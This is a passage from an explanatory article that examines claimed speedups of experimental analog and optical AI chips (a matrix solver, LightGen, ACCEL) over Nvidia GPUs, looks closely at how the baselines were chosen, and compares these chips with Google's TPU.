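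The GPU baseline is a single core. An H100 has more than 14,000 cores, and Zuo and colleagues assume that throughput is proportional to the number of cores. On that assumption, a solver 1,000 times faster than one core would have about 7% of the whole GPU's throughput, and a solver with the projected tenfold advantage would have less than 0.1%.

There is some justification for comparing the solver with one GPU core. A core has only a few million transistors, a manufacturer could put many solvers on one chip, and a GPU can't use all its cores efficiently on one small matrix. But the comparison should then be adjusted for chip area, and Zuo and colleagues say converters take up most of the solver's area. Their energy comparison is more robust because it doesn't depend on the number of cores. They project three to five times better energy efficiency for 128 × 128 matrices, and nearly 100 times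 in the best case.

Early accounts of the chip left out that it had been compared with a single GPU core. The paper's abstract compares the solver with "state-of-the-art digital processors" and doesn't mention a core. A press report on Peking University's site, *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), does say that the chip would need future improvements to reach that speed. An article on the Chinese portal NetEase presents the thousandfold speedup as an existing result and says that the chip can do a GPU's daily work in a minute. Live Science's *China solves 'century-old problem' with new analog chip* also uses the present tense in its headline, and compares the chip with whole GPUs.

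Sun Zhong told Chinese media that the chip would complement GPUs, not replace them. Making it larger will be difficult because the feedback wiring is fixed, the circuit has to activate every row at once, and it amplifies electrical noise. Zuo and colleagues say that even a 32 × 32 version needs a new chip design.

Researchers were working on larger problems by 2026, though partly in simulation. *RRAM circuit-enabled nonlinear precoding and bit precision analysis* (2026) simulates a related circuit for 128 antennas and 32 users, four times as many users as in the earlier test. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a November review, still lists converter precision as a design concern for matrix solvers. It suggests combining block splitting with high-precision arithmetic for large problems, as Zuo and colleagues did.

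### LightGen and the input device

LightGen generates pictures with light. A patterned surface condenses an input image, and a bundle of optical fibres samples the result. Each fibre carries a spot of light whose brightness and phase (the position of the wave in its cycle) represent some feature of the image. Another patterned surface turns these spots into a new picture.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation*, used an all-optical chip to generate images, remove noise, change artistic styles and build three-dimensional scenes. They report that its measured end-to-end speed and energy efficiency were each more than 100 times better than those of the best electronic chips. *All-optical chips for large-scale intelligent vision generation* (2026), a summary by the photonics company Lightelligence, identifies the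 baseline as Nvidia's A100. Zhang, in the South China Morning Post, calls the A100 Nvidia's leading AI hardware, although it was more than five years old by then.

Lightelligence puts LightGen's speed at 35,700 trillion operations a second. That is about 114 times the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion, which fits the claim of more than 100. The comparison may therefore use the A100's peak rate instead of a timed run, which would favour the A100. But counting the operations that light performs could favour LightGen by more. If a digital network needed 15 times fewer operations for the same result, as Chen and colleagues estimated for ACCEL, LightGen's advantage would fall to about eight times.

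LightGen produces pictures of up to 512 × 512 pixels. Lightelligence says that on specific tasks their quality is comparable to that of pictures from Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. This doesn't mean the chip can run Stable Diffusion or handle every request Stable Diffusion can. The examples in Lightelligence's summary are mostly animals and furniture.

According to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *New optical chip can help advance generative AI* (2025), the team used "relatively outdated input devices", and better ones could theoretically raise the computing advantage to seven orders of magnitude, a factor of about ten million. Lightelligence gives a theoretical speed of 5.69 billion trillion operations a second, about 160,000 times the measured speed, with a faster light modulator, the device that puts each image into the beam. If only the modulator changed, Amdahl's law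 implies that the current one takes up more than 99.999% of the running time.

The hundredfold advantage was measured with a slow input device, so a faster one should increase it. But the ten-million-fold figure requires everything else in the system to keep up, including the equipment that supplies the images and records the results.

*Photonic computing chips under the speed-complexity trade-off* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by some of LightGen's designers, explains that complex tasks need programmability, low noise and strongly nonlinear operations, which are hard to achieve with light alone. Adding electronics makes the system more capable but also slower and less efficient. LightGen is still a research chip, but it is a considerable step up from ACCEL. It has more than two million optical neurons, compared with 320,000 elements in ACCEL's two glass plates, and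 it generates images instead of sorting them.

### How one specialised chip reached wide use

Specialised hardware can become important even if it does only one job well. Google's original tensor processing unit (TPU) could run trained neural networks but couldn't train them. Jouppi and colleagues described it in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), which the ACCEL paper cites.

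In 2013, Google estimated that it would need twice as much data-centre capacity if its users spoke to voice search for three minutes a day. It took 15 months to design and deploy the TPU, which it began using in 2015. In tests, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than the Nvidia K80 GPU or Intel server processor that Google was then using. The test programs represented 95% of the neural-network work that Google's data centres did for users.

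This ratio is much smaller than 478, but it applied to work that Google already did on a huge scale. Google could pay for the chip, install it in its own data centers and adapt its TensorFlow software so that existing programs would run on it. The TPU used conventional digital circuits, so Google didn't have to make a new kind of memory cell or optical part reliable first.

Researchers build laboratory chips such as ACCEL to test whether an unfamiliar physical effect can do useful arithmetic at all, and a company is unlikely to pay for a product before someone has shown that. The solver's 24-bit precision, for example, is valuable even if the solver never achieves the thousandfold speedup.

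### The four claims side by side

| | ACCEL | Matrix solver | LightGen | Phase-change chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Task | Sorting pictures into three categories | Solving matrix equations | Generating and altering images | Rebuilding the brain's surface |
| Headline ratio | 3,000 | 1,000 | Over 100 | 478 |
| Quantity | Latency | Throughput | Operations a second | Latency |
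| Baseline | A100, one picture at a time | One H100 core | A100 | A100 |
| Basis of the ratio | Measurements of the chip's stages | Projection from small circuits | Measured speed | Measurement and simulation |
| Main limit | At most 16 categories | Largest rough-solving array is 8 × 8 | Slow input device, limited programmability | Ratio falls to 50 at the other end of its range |
| Later work | LightGen | Simulation of a related, larger circuit | Review by members of the team | No public replication or product |

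The largest headline ratio in the table, ACCEL's 3,000, is based on measurements, while the solver's 1,000 is a projection. The size of a ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether it is exaggerated. The baseline is a better guide, since ACCEL was compared with an A100 that had too little work to use its full capacity, and the solver was compared with a tiny fraction of a GPU.

Similar headlines in the future will be easier to judge with the two running times behind the ratio. If an article gives only operations per second, the number may depend on how the researchers counted operations. If it gives no running time for the new chip, the speed may be a projection. If the GPU already finishes in a quarter of a millisecond, the user may not notice even a real 3,000-fold speedup.
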